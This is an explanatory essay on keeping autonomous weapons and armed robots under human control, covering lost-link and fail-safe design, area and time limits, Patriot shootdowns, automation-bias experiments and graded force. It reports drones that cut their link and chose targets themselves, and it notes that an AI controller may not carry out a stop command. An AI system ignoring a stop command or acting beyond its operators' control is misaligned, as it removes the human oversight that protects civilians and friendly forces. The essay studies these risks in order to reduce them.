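To reach a safe state, such a robot therefore has to lower its body to the ground before cutting the power. Its motors, joint sensors and computing must keep working for the second or two this takes. One solution is to give the lowering routine its own small battery and processor. The robot is then fail-operational for just long enough to lie down, while its weapon can lock at once.

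### Limits on area and time

The responses so far depend on the machine detecting that something is wrong, which the Cruise car did not do until its wheel slipped. Limits on area and time work without detecting a fault. If a physical stop or separate controller restricts a gun to firing into one square kilometre for ten minutes, the gun can wrongly shoot only people who are in that area during that time, even if its software misidentifies every one of them. The designer does not have to predict the fault, just as an engineer calculating the safety of a fuze can assume that the software will always fail.

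When a robot moves at a constant speed, the area it could reach after a failure grows with the square of the time it keeps moving. Suppose an armed drone flies at 20 metres a second and its positioning fails, so that it no longer keeps to its permitted area. If its flight time is limited to 30 minutes, a figure invented for this example, it could end up anywhere within 36 kilometres, a circle of about 4,070 square kilometres. A five-minute limit reduces the distance to 6 kilometres and the area to about 113 square kilometres, a thirty-sixth of the size.

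The two limits also fail for different reasons. An area limit needs a correct position, which an enemy can corrupt by jamming or imitating satellite signals, while a time limit needs only a clock. A small battery is a more reliable time limit than a clock, because no software error can make it last longer. Neither limit protects people inside the area, so both help a great deal over empty sea but very little over a town. Whoever sets the limits also relies on what they know about the area at the time, and people may move into it later.

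The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons limited a weapon's engagements only by time, requiring them to be completed within a period consistent with what commanders and operators intended. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), adds limits on geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints. Human Rights Watch (2023) finds the directive inadequate overall but considers this change an improvement.

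A weapon that can't stay within these limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. If it has lost its link to the operator, it must end the engagement. For a munition already in the air, that means disarming, diverting or self-destructing. Each of these has its own hazards, and the directive doesn't specify which to use.

### A perimeter robot loses its link, then its camera

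Suppose a wheeled robot with a pepper-spray launcher patrols inside the fence of a storage depot. Its rules and numbers are invented. The control room sends it an authenticated signal every second, and three missed signals in a row count as a lost link. A guard watching the live video can unlock the launcher for one incident, for up to 60 seconds. The launcher locks again when the time runs out or the link is lost.

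| State | What the robot may do | Launcher | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link and camera working | Patrol, give spoken warnings and call a guard | Locked until a guard unlocks it for one incident | – |
| Link lost | Back away from people and drive slowly to its dock, or stop if it has touched anything | Locked, with any earlier permission cancelled | Once the link returns, a guard who has checked the live picture |
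| Link and camera lost | Brake, flash its lights and sound a tone | Locked and cut off from power | Nobody remotely |
| Link back, camera still dead | Stay where it is and report the fault | Locked and cut off from power | A technician at the robot, then a supervisor in the control room |

At 2:10 a.m. the robot is facing a man at the fence, and a guard has just unlocked the launcher. The link drops, and three seconds later the launcher locks. The robot backs away and heads for its dock. At 2:12 its camera fails, and it stops because it can no longer see whether anyone is in its path.

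When the link returns at 2:15, the robot regains only its ability to report. Its launcher stays locked until a technician has repaired and tested the camera on the spot and a supervisor has then re-armed the launcher. Letting the robot resume what it was doing at 2:10, with its launcher unlocked, would be bad design because the man may have left and the person nearest the robot may be a guard who has come to find out why it went silent. Both the technician and the supervisor are needed because the supervisor may be unable to check the hardware, and the technician may not know what else is happening at the depot.

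The table follows one rule: a fault can only remove permissions, and only a person can restore them. The robot therefore ends up in the same state whatever order the faults occur in. If the camera had failed before the link, the robot would still have finished with its brakes on and its launcher cut off from power. The rule also prevents a link that keeps dropping and returning from unlocking the launcher.

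A drawback of this rule is that an intruder with a cheap jammer can make the robot leave, although the control room can treat lost contact as an alarm and send a guard. The robot's brakes also need a manual release that a rescuer can reach, in case the robot has stopped against someone. With these two additions, the depot loses little when the robot stops or leaves.

### How well do weapons switch themselves off?

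The largest body of field evidence on weapons that disable themselves comes from mines and cluster munitions. Amended Protocol II of 1996, part of a treaty restricting certain conventional weapons, sets two limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or similar means. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

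Out of 1,000 mines, then, up to 100 may remain after 30 days, but no more than one may still work by day 120. The back-up relies on an essential component, such as a battery, running out for good, so it is more dependable in principle than self-destruction, which needs a detonator to work at the right moment after weeks in the mud. The perimeter robot applies the same idea, because its launcher locks when the once-a-second signal stops arriving.

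These are design requirements, and a device can perform far worse in the field than it was designed to. The M85 is a bomblet that an artillery shell scatters over its target. It should explode on impact, and a delayed self-destruct device should set it off if it doesn't. Most published claims put its failure rate below 1%, and some governments wanted a proposed ban on cluster munitions to exempt weapons of this kind.

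King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, surveyed the sites in southern Lebanon where Israel fired M85s in 2006 and put the failure rate at around 10%. The three sites with enough data for a firm figure had rates of 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. The count was conservative because it excluded cases in which a whole container had failed to open properly. The publisher, the mine-clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid, was not neutral about cluster munitions, but one of the researchers was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment and another had been a British Army bomb-disposal officer.

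King and colleagues found several reasons for the gap. Testers usually fired the bomblets onto hard ground, where the impact fuze works best, so few bomblets needed the self-destruct device and the tests didn't reveal its failures. The Israeli bomblets were also several years older than those in Norway's tests. Finally, the M85 arms by spinning at a rate that depends on the charge that fires the shell, and the fastest shots produced more duds.

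Some of the duds had a fault that disabled both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device, because both depended on the same slide moving into place. If the bomblet was damaged as it left the shell, or hit by fragments from another bomblet, the slide could fail to move and neither mechanism could work. The design therefore had a common-cause failure, and the self-destruct device was a backup only for faults that occurred after the slide had moved.

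The M85 still failed much less often than older American bomblets without self-destruction, though King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from the self-destruct device rather than from better manufacture, design or storage. Even a low failure rate leaves many duds when enough bomblets are used. Norwegian People's Aid calculates that if only 1% of the bomblets used in southern Lebanon had failed, roughly 40,000 duds would have remained. This implies that about four million bomblets were used, so a 10% failure rate would have left about 400,000 duds.

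A disarmed weapon can still be dangerous. Norwegian testers put M85 duds that had never armed into a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling and transport, and 19.4% exploded, according to Norwegian People's Aid. Manufacturers had described such duds as non-hazardous. A crew that finds a crashed drone with its safety lock engaged should be as careful with it as with an armed one.

None of these percentages apply to robots, because robots aren't ejected spinning from shells, but shared parts and unrealistic tests can undermine a robot's back-ups too.

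### When jamming is a reason to carry on

A security robot can abandon its task when it loses contact, but a drone on a battlefield faces an enemy who is trying to cut its link. If every drone turns back when its link fails, the enemy can turn drones back by jamming them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jamming cuts the link on seven flights out of ten. The army would then have to launch ten drones to get three to their targets.

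A drone that carries on after its link fails can either continue towards a target the operator has already picked or search for one itself. If it continues, the scene may change in the last seconds, such as when a civilian car pulls up beside a targeted tank, or the tracker may slip onto another object. Searching puts at risk everything in the search area that the software could mistake for a target.

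In 2012, a Department of Defense directive explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons carried by uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such clause. Like the 2012 version, it requires senior officials to approve weapons with an autonomous mode, except for certain defensive uses, and a drone that starts choosing targets when its link fails has such a mode. But engineers now have to work out the required lost-link behaviour from the definitions.

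Pressure to let robots choose targets without a human is growing. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to do this when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that a human always chooses the target, and one told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

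In an account published on 10 June 2026, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, with nobody involved in the final decision to attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones cut their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and strike targets. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, citing Ars Technica, adds that the quadcopters flew a pre-programmed route of three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode called "Terminator" and searched a set area for anything belonging to the enemy.

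The drones sent back no video and made no recording of the attack. Ordinary reconnaissance drones later filmed destroyed equipment, including a truck, and the bodies of several soldiers. This footage is evidence that the attack succeeded, but it can't show how the drones chose their targets or whether they nearly struck something else. The account comes from one person in the drone industry, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy called the test a one-off. Ukraine officially forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack.

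If the account is accurate, nobody could override the Ukrainian drones after they stopped communicating, just as nobody could call back the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia. Only the search area and flight time limited what the Ukrainian drones could attack.

Jamming is only one of the military reasons for such weapons. Small Wars Journal lists speed, scale and survivability among the advantages that armed forces claim for greater autonomy. A drone that never transmits gives the enemy no signal to trace, and a unit can launch more autonomous drones than it has pilots.

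Objectors doubt that software can make the judgements the law of war requires: whether a target is military, whether the likely civilian harm is excessive and what precautions are possible. RBC-Ukraine also mentions a serious risk of hitting friendly troops or civilian objects. After a mistake, there may be no operator's log or video to show what went wrong. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds that responsibility could be spread among the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it. It calls for clear limits on where and when adaptive weapons may operate and a reliable way to intervene, though only the limits are possible for a drone in radio silence.

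Jamming is a much better reason to let a drone finish an attack on a target its operator has chosen than to let it search for a target itself. How far finishing an attack can replace searching depends largely on where the jamming begins. If the link fails only in the last few hundred metres, the operator can see the target and lock the drone onto it before losing contact. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a Ukrainian drone battalion, told reporters that current drones work this way, with a person giving the final command. If the jamming covers the whole approach, the operator never sees the target. The army then has to find a link that resists jamming, such as a fibre-optic cable, or use a drone that either turns back or decides for itself what to attack.

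Kokhanovskyy's current company is building ALITA, a battery of 64 interceptor drones meant to destroy attack drones, reconnaissance drones and helicopters. The interceptors launch automatically, but an operator has to give the final command to strike. The company plans for two people to run the whole battery.

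## Can a person stop it in time?

The ALITA battery's interceptors strike only if the operator gives the final command, so none strike if the operator falls asleep. If its makers instead let the interceptors strike unless the operator objected, a person would still be at the controls, but every strike would go ahead while that person slept.

### What silence means

A person can intervene at three points. If the machine needs approval, it proposes an action and waits for permission. If a person has a veto, the machine goes ahead unless they object. An emergency stop comes after the machine has begun to use force, so it can only limit the harm.

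The Patriot missile system allows three kinds of human control. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a personal account by a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, explains that in semi-automatic mode a battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, an operator can still abort a missile in flight.

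| Control | What the machine does | If the operator says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Proposes a target and waits | It holds fire, and a real attack may get through |
| Veto during action | Begins an engagement and continues | It fires, even if the target is wrong |
| Emergency stop afterwards | Has fired and may fire again | The missile flies on, or the gun keeps shooting |

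A veto system treats an operator's silence as consent, whether the operator agrees with the machine, is looking at another screen or has lost the link.

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, uses a ten-level scale of automation to plan a missile-control display. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves, so it does nothing if the person doesn't respond. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to object and acts if they don't respond.

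Crews can also lose track of which mode a system is in. After a Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003, commanders wanted a second look before any further shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference later created a false ballistic missile track on the display, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker found the US Navy F/A-18.

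The second look had become an approval the officer did not intend. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, counts both Patriot shootdowns as cases with a person in the loop. For the F/A-18, that is true only in that a person gave an order before the shot. If the display had warned that readying a launcher would fire it, the officer might not have made the mistake.

Aborting a missile after launch helps only if someone learns something new before impact. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting, but Hawley thought this unfair and believes the crew never knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

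On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E over Serbia stopped a strike after releasing the bomb. They were steering it by its onboard camera towards a suspected radar site. According to Scharre, the picture became clearer 12 seconds before impact and appeared to show a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer diverted the bomb into an empty field. To do this, the crew needed a camera, a working link to the bomb and somewhere harmless to send it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a possible future air-to-air missile that would find its own target where communications are jammed, and that nobody could overrule after launch.

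### A budget in seconds

Any of these controls is useful only if the person has time to use it. In an invented example, an object approaches a ship at 300 metres a second. The ship's radar detects it at 6 kilometres, and the crew must destroy it before it comes within 1.5 kilometres. The object covers the 4.5 kilometres in between in 15 seconds. If the software takes 3 seconds to classify it and the interceptor takes 5 seconds to reach it, 7 seconds remain for a person:

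time for a person = (detection distance − stopping distance) / speed − classification time − interceptor flight time

In those 7 seconds the operator has to notice the alarm, look at the track, decide and press a button. If the object flies at 600 metres a second, it covers the distance in 7.5 seconds. The software and the interceptor need 8 seconds, so there is no time to ask the operator.

If the radar detects the slower object at 12 kilometres instead of 6, the operator has 27 seconds instead of 7. Doubling the range nearly quadruples the operator's time because the software and the interceptor take no longer than before.

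A person walking at 1.4 metres a second takes about 36 seconds to cover 50 metres to a fence. In that time a guard can look at the video, speak through the robot's loudspeaker and listen to the answer. The guard can often take longer, because a person who has only reached a fence has done little harm.

An operator has less time for each object when several arrive together. If seven arrive at once, the ship's operator has one second for each. If the two people running an ALITA battery had to approve strikes by all 64 interceptors, splitting the approvals between them and taking 7 seconds for each, they would need almost four minutes. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers about 11 kilometres in that time.

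A robot does more harm the longer a person takes to trigger its emergency stop. If a faulty gun begins a wrong engagement every 10 seconds and its operator takes 35 seconds to understand the problem and stop it, the gun begins four wrong engagements. Scharre treats this delay as a key part of a weapon's "damage potential", along with the danger of its task and surroundings.

### Long watches and sudden alarms

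These calculations hold only if the operator is alert when the alarm comes. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

Patriot crews face a harder version of this task, because they may wait for days. After the shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley was on the team that investigated. The team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and observing Patriot training and operations, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

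This was a case study, so it cannot show how often crews miss errors. Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. Training emphasised rote drills, and the Army had reduced both training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley had set out the same concerns in an unpublished paper in 1992, so his conclusions were not just hindsight. A senior member of the Army's own inquiry later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

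Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Even good training may not be enough, because people are very bad at staying alert while monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's labels and trained them on cases like those of 2003. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

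### Wrong advice and untrained people

Even an alert operator can accept a wrong answer from the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 people in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second per picture. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot gave its assessment, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

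The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but they did not know that it agreed or disagreed at random. Their first answers were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%, little better than chance. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

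The experiment made bad advice unusually hard to resist. Participants could not check who was right because the mark had vanished, and they got no feedback between rounds. Those who changed their minds had been less sure to begin with. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to imitate real military targeting. The task shows how people behave when they are uncertain and cannot verify the advice, and an operator with a blurred image and a few seconds to decide can be in the same position.

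Cummings and Guerlain studied a task in which the information was still available. They asked 64 undergraduates to use a printed table to choose which Tomahawk cruise missile in flight to redirect to a new target. In one of two trials, symbols on the table showed the computer's rating of each missile. The students decided faster with the ratings but were no more accurate overall. For half of them, the top-rated missile was the wrong choice because they had received intelligence that the computer's formula could not include. These students made significantly more mistakes than those whose ratings were right.

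The researchers then removed the recommendations from their next prototype. The computer would still find every missile that could reach the target, which is tedious work for a person, but the operator would choose among them without a ranking. This was a cautious response to a small, paper-based experiment with students, and the researchers planned to reconsider it after more realistic tests.

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of its wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which could be wrong, from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and were allowed to change their answer. Among those advised by the AI, people who knew least about AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance was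 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their ability. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, but the result is a reason to doubt that a short introduction to AI makes an operator more careful.

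*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. An operator who can approve a shot with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it will probably refuse too rarely.

People can also rely on a machine too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. A human check can therefore add little if the person either copies the machine or ignores it.

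### Does training help?

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9%. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

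The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that its testing was unfinished. This information made little difference to how often the public changed theirs.

Training may explain the difference, but the experiment could not isolate its effect. On practice questions without time pressure, the cadets answered 77% correctly and the public 52%, which is close to guessing between two options. People who are guessing have less reason to defend their answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups also took the test three years apart. The cadets were students, so the result may not apply to weapon crews at the end of a long watch.

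The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which looks too high. They say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions gave AI advice, so there should be about 1,560 trials with advice in total, close to the published count of 1,592. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant, where keeping a correct answer would count as rejecting advice. This problem does not account for the cadets' advantage on wrong advice. If the cadets were right more often at first, as they were during practice, they had more correct answers that wrong advice could lead them to abandon.

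Studies of other professions give a mixed picture:

- *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four of the latter used experts doing tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker.
- Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots on how to respond to ice on an aircraft. As Cummings and Guerlain report, pilots with correct computer advice did better than pilots with no advice, but pilots with wrong advice did worse.
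- *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites evidence that less experienced radiologists followed an AI system's advice more often. In another study, however, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

These results suggest that expertise helps people reject wrong advice when they can check it. There is much less evidence that expertise keeps them watchful when the machine is silent. The West Point experiment could not test this, because its participants always answered before the adviser did.

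### Helping the supervisor

A display can show how uncertain the software is. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that trained people can use this information, but Agarwal and colleagues' participants relaxed when the AI was confident. A high confidence score will therefore make some operators less careful, which is dangerous if the score is poorly calibrated.

Explanations have a similar weakness. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. Designers should therefore show facts that an operator can check at a glance. The crew of the Vincennes needed an arrow showing that the airliner was climbing. On the Gettysburg, the age of the last identification reply would have been more useful than a paragraph on why the software classified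 a jet as hostile.

Another method is to ask for the operator's own judgement before revealing the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) to support designs that make people verify advice independently. But Holbrook's participants answered first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Nobody in that experiment saw the robot's opinion first, so it cannot show how much worse participants would have done if they had.

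One remedy is to keep a security robot's launcher locked if either the guard or the software vetoes its use, without asking the guard to reconsider. This suits a guard who has 36 seconds, but a ship's crew with 7 seconds may not have time for two separate judgements.

The number of robots per supervisor also needs a limit. As an invented example, suppose each robot needs 20 seconds of attention at random times in every 10 minutes. If one person supervises three robots, the chance that the person is already busy when one of them calls is about 7%. With ten robots, it is about 26%. These estimates are optimistic because fog or a coordinated intrusion would make many robots call at once. The limit should depend on how many calls a person can handle during such an event. A robot that gets no answer should not use force.

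Finally, crews can practise with faults that an instructor introduces without warning. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from the NATO-accredited air-power centre JAPCC, recommends regular practice with simulated critical events. It also recommends having operators approve actions rather than veto them, except when there is almost no time, because approval keeps the operator active. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer built for less experienced Patriot crews. Hawley supports training on "tough cases" but warns that it is hard to simulate the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to step in.

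Instructors can also use injected faults to measure how well a crew judges the system's decisions to fire. An instructor could insert 50 false missile tracks and 50 that represent real missiles into a simulator over several months, then count how many wrong shots the crew stops and how many necessary shots it blocks. Without both counts, a buyer cannot know what the human check adds. Instructors must keep live weapons disconnected during the exercise, and crews need a reliable way to know when it has ended, or they may dismiss a real attack as another test.

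### A stop button outside the software

An AI controller may not carry out a person's stop command, so the command needs a path that bypasses the controller. The simplest is a button wired to a switch in the weapon's firing circuit. Pressing the button cuts power to the circuit without relying on any software.

International standards for industrial machinery allow two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts power to the motors at once. The other cuts power only after the motors have brought the machine to a controlled halt. A robot that may use force might need both, because its weapon should lose power immediately but a legged body needs a moment to lower itself to the ground. With either kind, the button stays engaged until someone deliberately resets it, and resetting it must not restart the machine.

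A wired stop button protects only people close enough to reach it. A supervisor in a control room needs a radio link, which can fail. The perimeter robot's launcher locks when the link breaks, but a ship's gun that must keep firing through jamming can't use this safeguard.

The stop should also act on the weapon directly. On the Gettysburg, calls to cease fire relied on other crew members to carry them out. A button that any of several trained officers could press would have removed that step, though it would also have let one mistaken officer halt the ship's defence. Crews need to test the button regularly because a broken one can go unnoticed until someone needs it.

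### Judgement or speed

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* calls the debate about human control "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical". Much of it is about who ought to decide, but the two sides also disagree on the factual question of whether people make fewer harmful mistakes than machines.

The best-known case for human judgement comes from a Soviet warning centre, where computers indicated on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. Scharre explains that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov relied on his knowledge of how a nuclear war would begin, which the satellites' sensors could not have measured.

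Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, makes a similar argument about ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and telling these apart takes an understanding of people and context that Ramos thinks more data and computing power will not give machines. Scharre adds that a person can limit the damage even after failing to prevent the first error. The Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, but people then halted the system. A fully autonomous version might have repeated the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

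People also make mistakes. In Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, Ramos authorised soldiers to shoot at a target that snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts all indicated was the enemy. The fire wounded two American Rangers. Ramos accepts that software might have detected a contradiction in the reports, but wants it to inform the decision rather than make it.

The argument that people are too slow to intervene is strongest in missile defence. Hawley has criticised the Patriot's automatic mode for decades, but he thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against large numbers of incoming ballistic missiles, because people checking each one could be overwhelmed. Scharre compares this with chess, where a person and a computer together can play better than either alone, but only if they have time. With 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person adds nothing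 and may introduce errors.

Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons, argues instead that when there is too little time to intervene, a commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where and when to use the weapon. An operator normally controls the Phalanx gun and switches it to automatic only when there are too many threats for a person to follow. This makes sense over open sea, where few harmless objects behave like missiles, but it offers much less protection if a civilian aircraft arrives after the switch to automatic.

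Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy in their fact-checking task was to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and send the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. For weapons, the safety of such a policy would depend on the accuracy of the confidence scores. The Air Force's target-recognition program reported high confidence even when it was usually wrong, so this policy would never have sent its worst errors to a person.

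Both sides can agree on the easy cases. A person should decide when the scene is confusing but there is plenty of time, and Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. The Patriot crews in 2003 had little time and a cluttered sky. Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground", where the machine still needs a person at critical moments but the person is in a poor position to help.

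After the second shootdown, the US Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to get approval, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. The batteries fired no more missiles. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came either, so the war did not show how many threats crews would have missed under the rule.

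## Does starting with less force make mistakes less harmful?

A robot that begins with a spoken warning leaves more time to correct a mistake than one that begins with a shot, and the person's reaction to the warning is evidence of what they intend. A graded response can therefore limit force, gather information or both. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) describes two American military versions. In the older one, soldiers who had already judged someone hostile would shout, show a weapon, shove, fire a warning shot and finally shoot to kill. Soldiers use the later one to find out whether someone is hostile. They shout, "shock" the person with a spotlight or dazzling laser, show a weapon, take a split second to look again and only then shoot.

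A robot that only limits its force still hurts the wrong person, though less badly. It may discover the mistake before it hurts anyone if it also uses the early steps to gather evidence.

### Six steps in a storage yard

Suppose a robot guards a yard at night and someone walks towards a fuel tank. The robot and its steps are invented.

| Step | What the robot can learn | How a harmless person can fail |
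|---|---|---|
| Detect | Where the person is and how fast they are moving | A night worker has left their badge in the van |
| Warn | Whether they react to a voice and a light | They are deaf, or don't know the language |
| Wait | Whether they stop, leave or keep coming | They freeze, or run the wrong way looking for the gate |
| Block | Whether they go round the robot or push past it | They think it is attacking and hit it |
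| Less-lethal force | Very little, because anyone in pain behaves erratically | They can't see the way out |
| Human decision | What a guard who knows the yard makes of the scene | The guard trusts a log that lists three ignored warnings |

A needless warning does almost no harm, so a robot can give one on much weaker evidence than it would need to use pepper spray. The less harmful early steps also provide most of the information. Once sprayed, someone who is coughing and half blind can't follow an order, so their failure to obey is not evidence of anything. If the robot sprays before a guard makes a decision, that decision can protect the person only from whatever comes after the spray. If there is time to ask a guard, the robot should ask before it uses any force.

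A robot that counts down from five while it waits for a person to comply may cause the disobedience it is testing for. An article in the police trade magazine Law Officer warns that a countdown makes both sides more agitated and reduces understanding.

Blocking carries a different risk, which is that the person may feel threatened and hit the robot. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) explains that American law generally lets people defend themselves if they reasonably fear imminent physical harm, even if they are wrong about the threat. A robot is property and has no right to defend itself, so destroying a robot is easier to justify than injuring a person. In one of the paper's examples, a robot quietly follows someone home at night, keeping what it calculates to be a polite distance, and then speeds up to pass. They also note that people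 understand what a man means when he steps back from a fight, but no robot movement has such a settled meaning. A blow against the robot is therefore weak evidence of criminal intent, and shouldn't lead the robot to use more force. The Policing Project would not let police robots deliberately obstruct people, except to protect them during a search and rescue or keep them away from a hazard.

### What an ignored warning proves

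An Army lawyer told the Harvard clinic that when a car keeps speeding after a warning shot, soldiers assume the driver has seen the shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose. But the clinic's interviewees described drivers who had the radio on, weren't wearing their glasses, had faulty brakes or were rushing a pregnant woman to hospital.

In an invented example, one in 1,000 people who approach the yard is an attacker. Attackers ignore a warning 90% of the time, and harmless people miss it 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 people, an average of 0.9 attackers and 99.9 harmless people will keep walking, so anyone who keeps walking after the warning has less than a 1% chance of being an attacker.

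If the robot repeats the warning and harmless people miss it independently each time, about 10 of them will miss both warnings. The chance that someone who ignores both is an attacker rises to about 7.5%. But if the harmless people missed the first warning because they are deaf, all 99.9 will miss the second as well, and the chance stays below 1%. A repeated shout, like a second identical camera, can fail for the same reason as the first. A flashing light is a better second warning because it can reach someone who didn't hear the shout.

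Some evidence about whether someone is a threat doesn't depend on that person understanding a warning. *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (Stars and Stripes, 2006) reports that Lieutenant General Pete Chiarelli, then the second-ranking American general in Iraq, wanted soldiers to count the people in an approaching car, because few if any suicide car bombers had carried a passenger. He also complained about shouting, because most of the soldiers couldn't speak Arabic.

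### Checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan

The best evidence on warnings that people misread comes from American checkpoints and convoys in Iraq. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011) draws on secret military logs of 13,963 incidents between 2004 and 2009. Most ended harmlessly, but 832 people died, including 681 civilians, 120 insurgents, and, making up the rest, Iraqi soldiers and police.

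In September 2008 an elderly man with cataracts drove a truck towards a convoy. Soldiers shouted, waved and showed their weapons, which he apparently couldn't see. He understood the warning shots that followed and tried to stop, but his brakes were poor and he lost control. The soldiers then shot him dead.

Nearly six civilians died for every insurgent, but this ratio doesn't measure the warnings' error rate because it counts only deaths. It leaves out attackers who turned back at the first shout and careless drivers who stopped. The units involved also wrote the logs themselves. One officer told the Harvard clinic that "nine times out of ten" people who came too close just weren't paying attention, but that was an estimate from memory.

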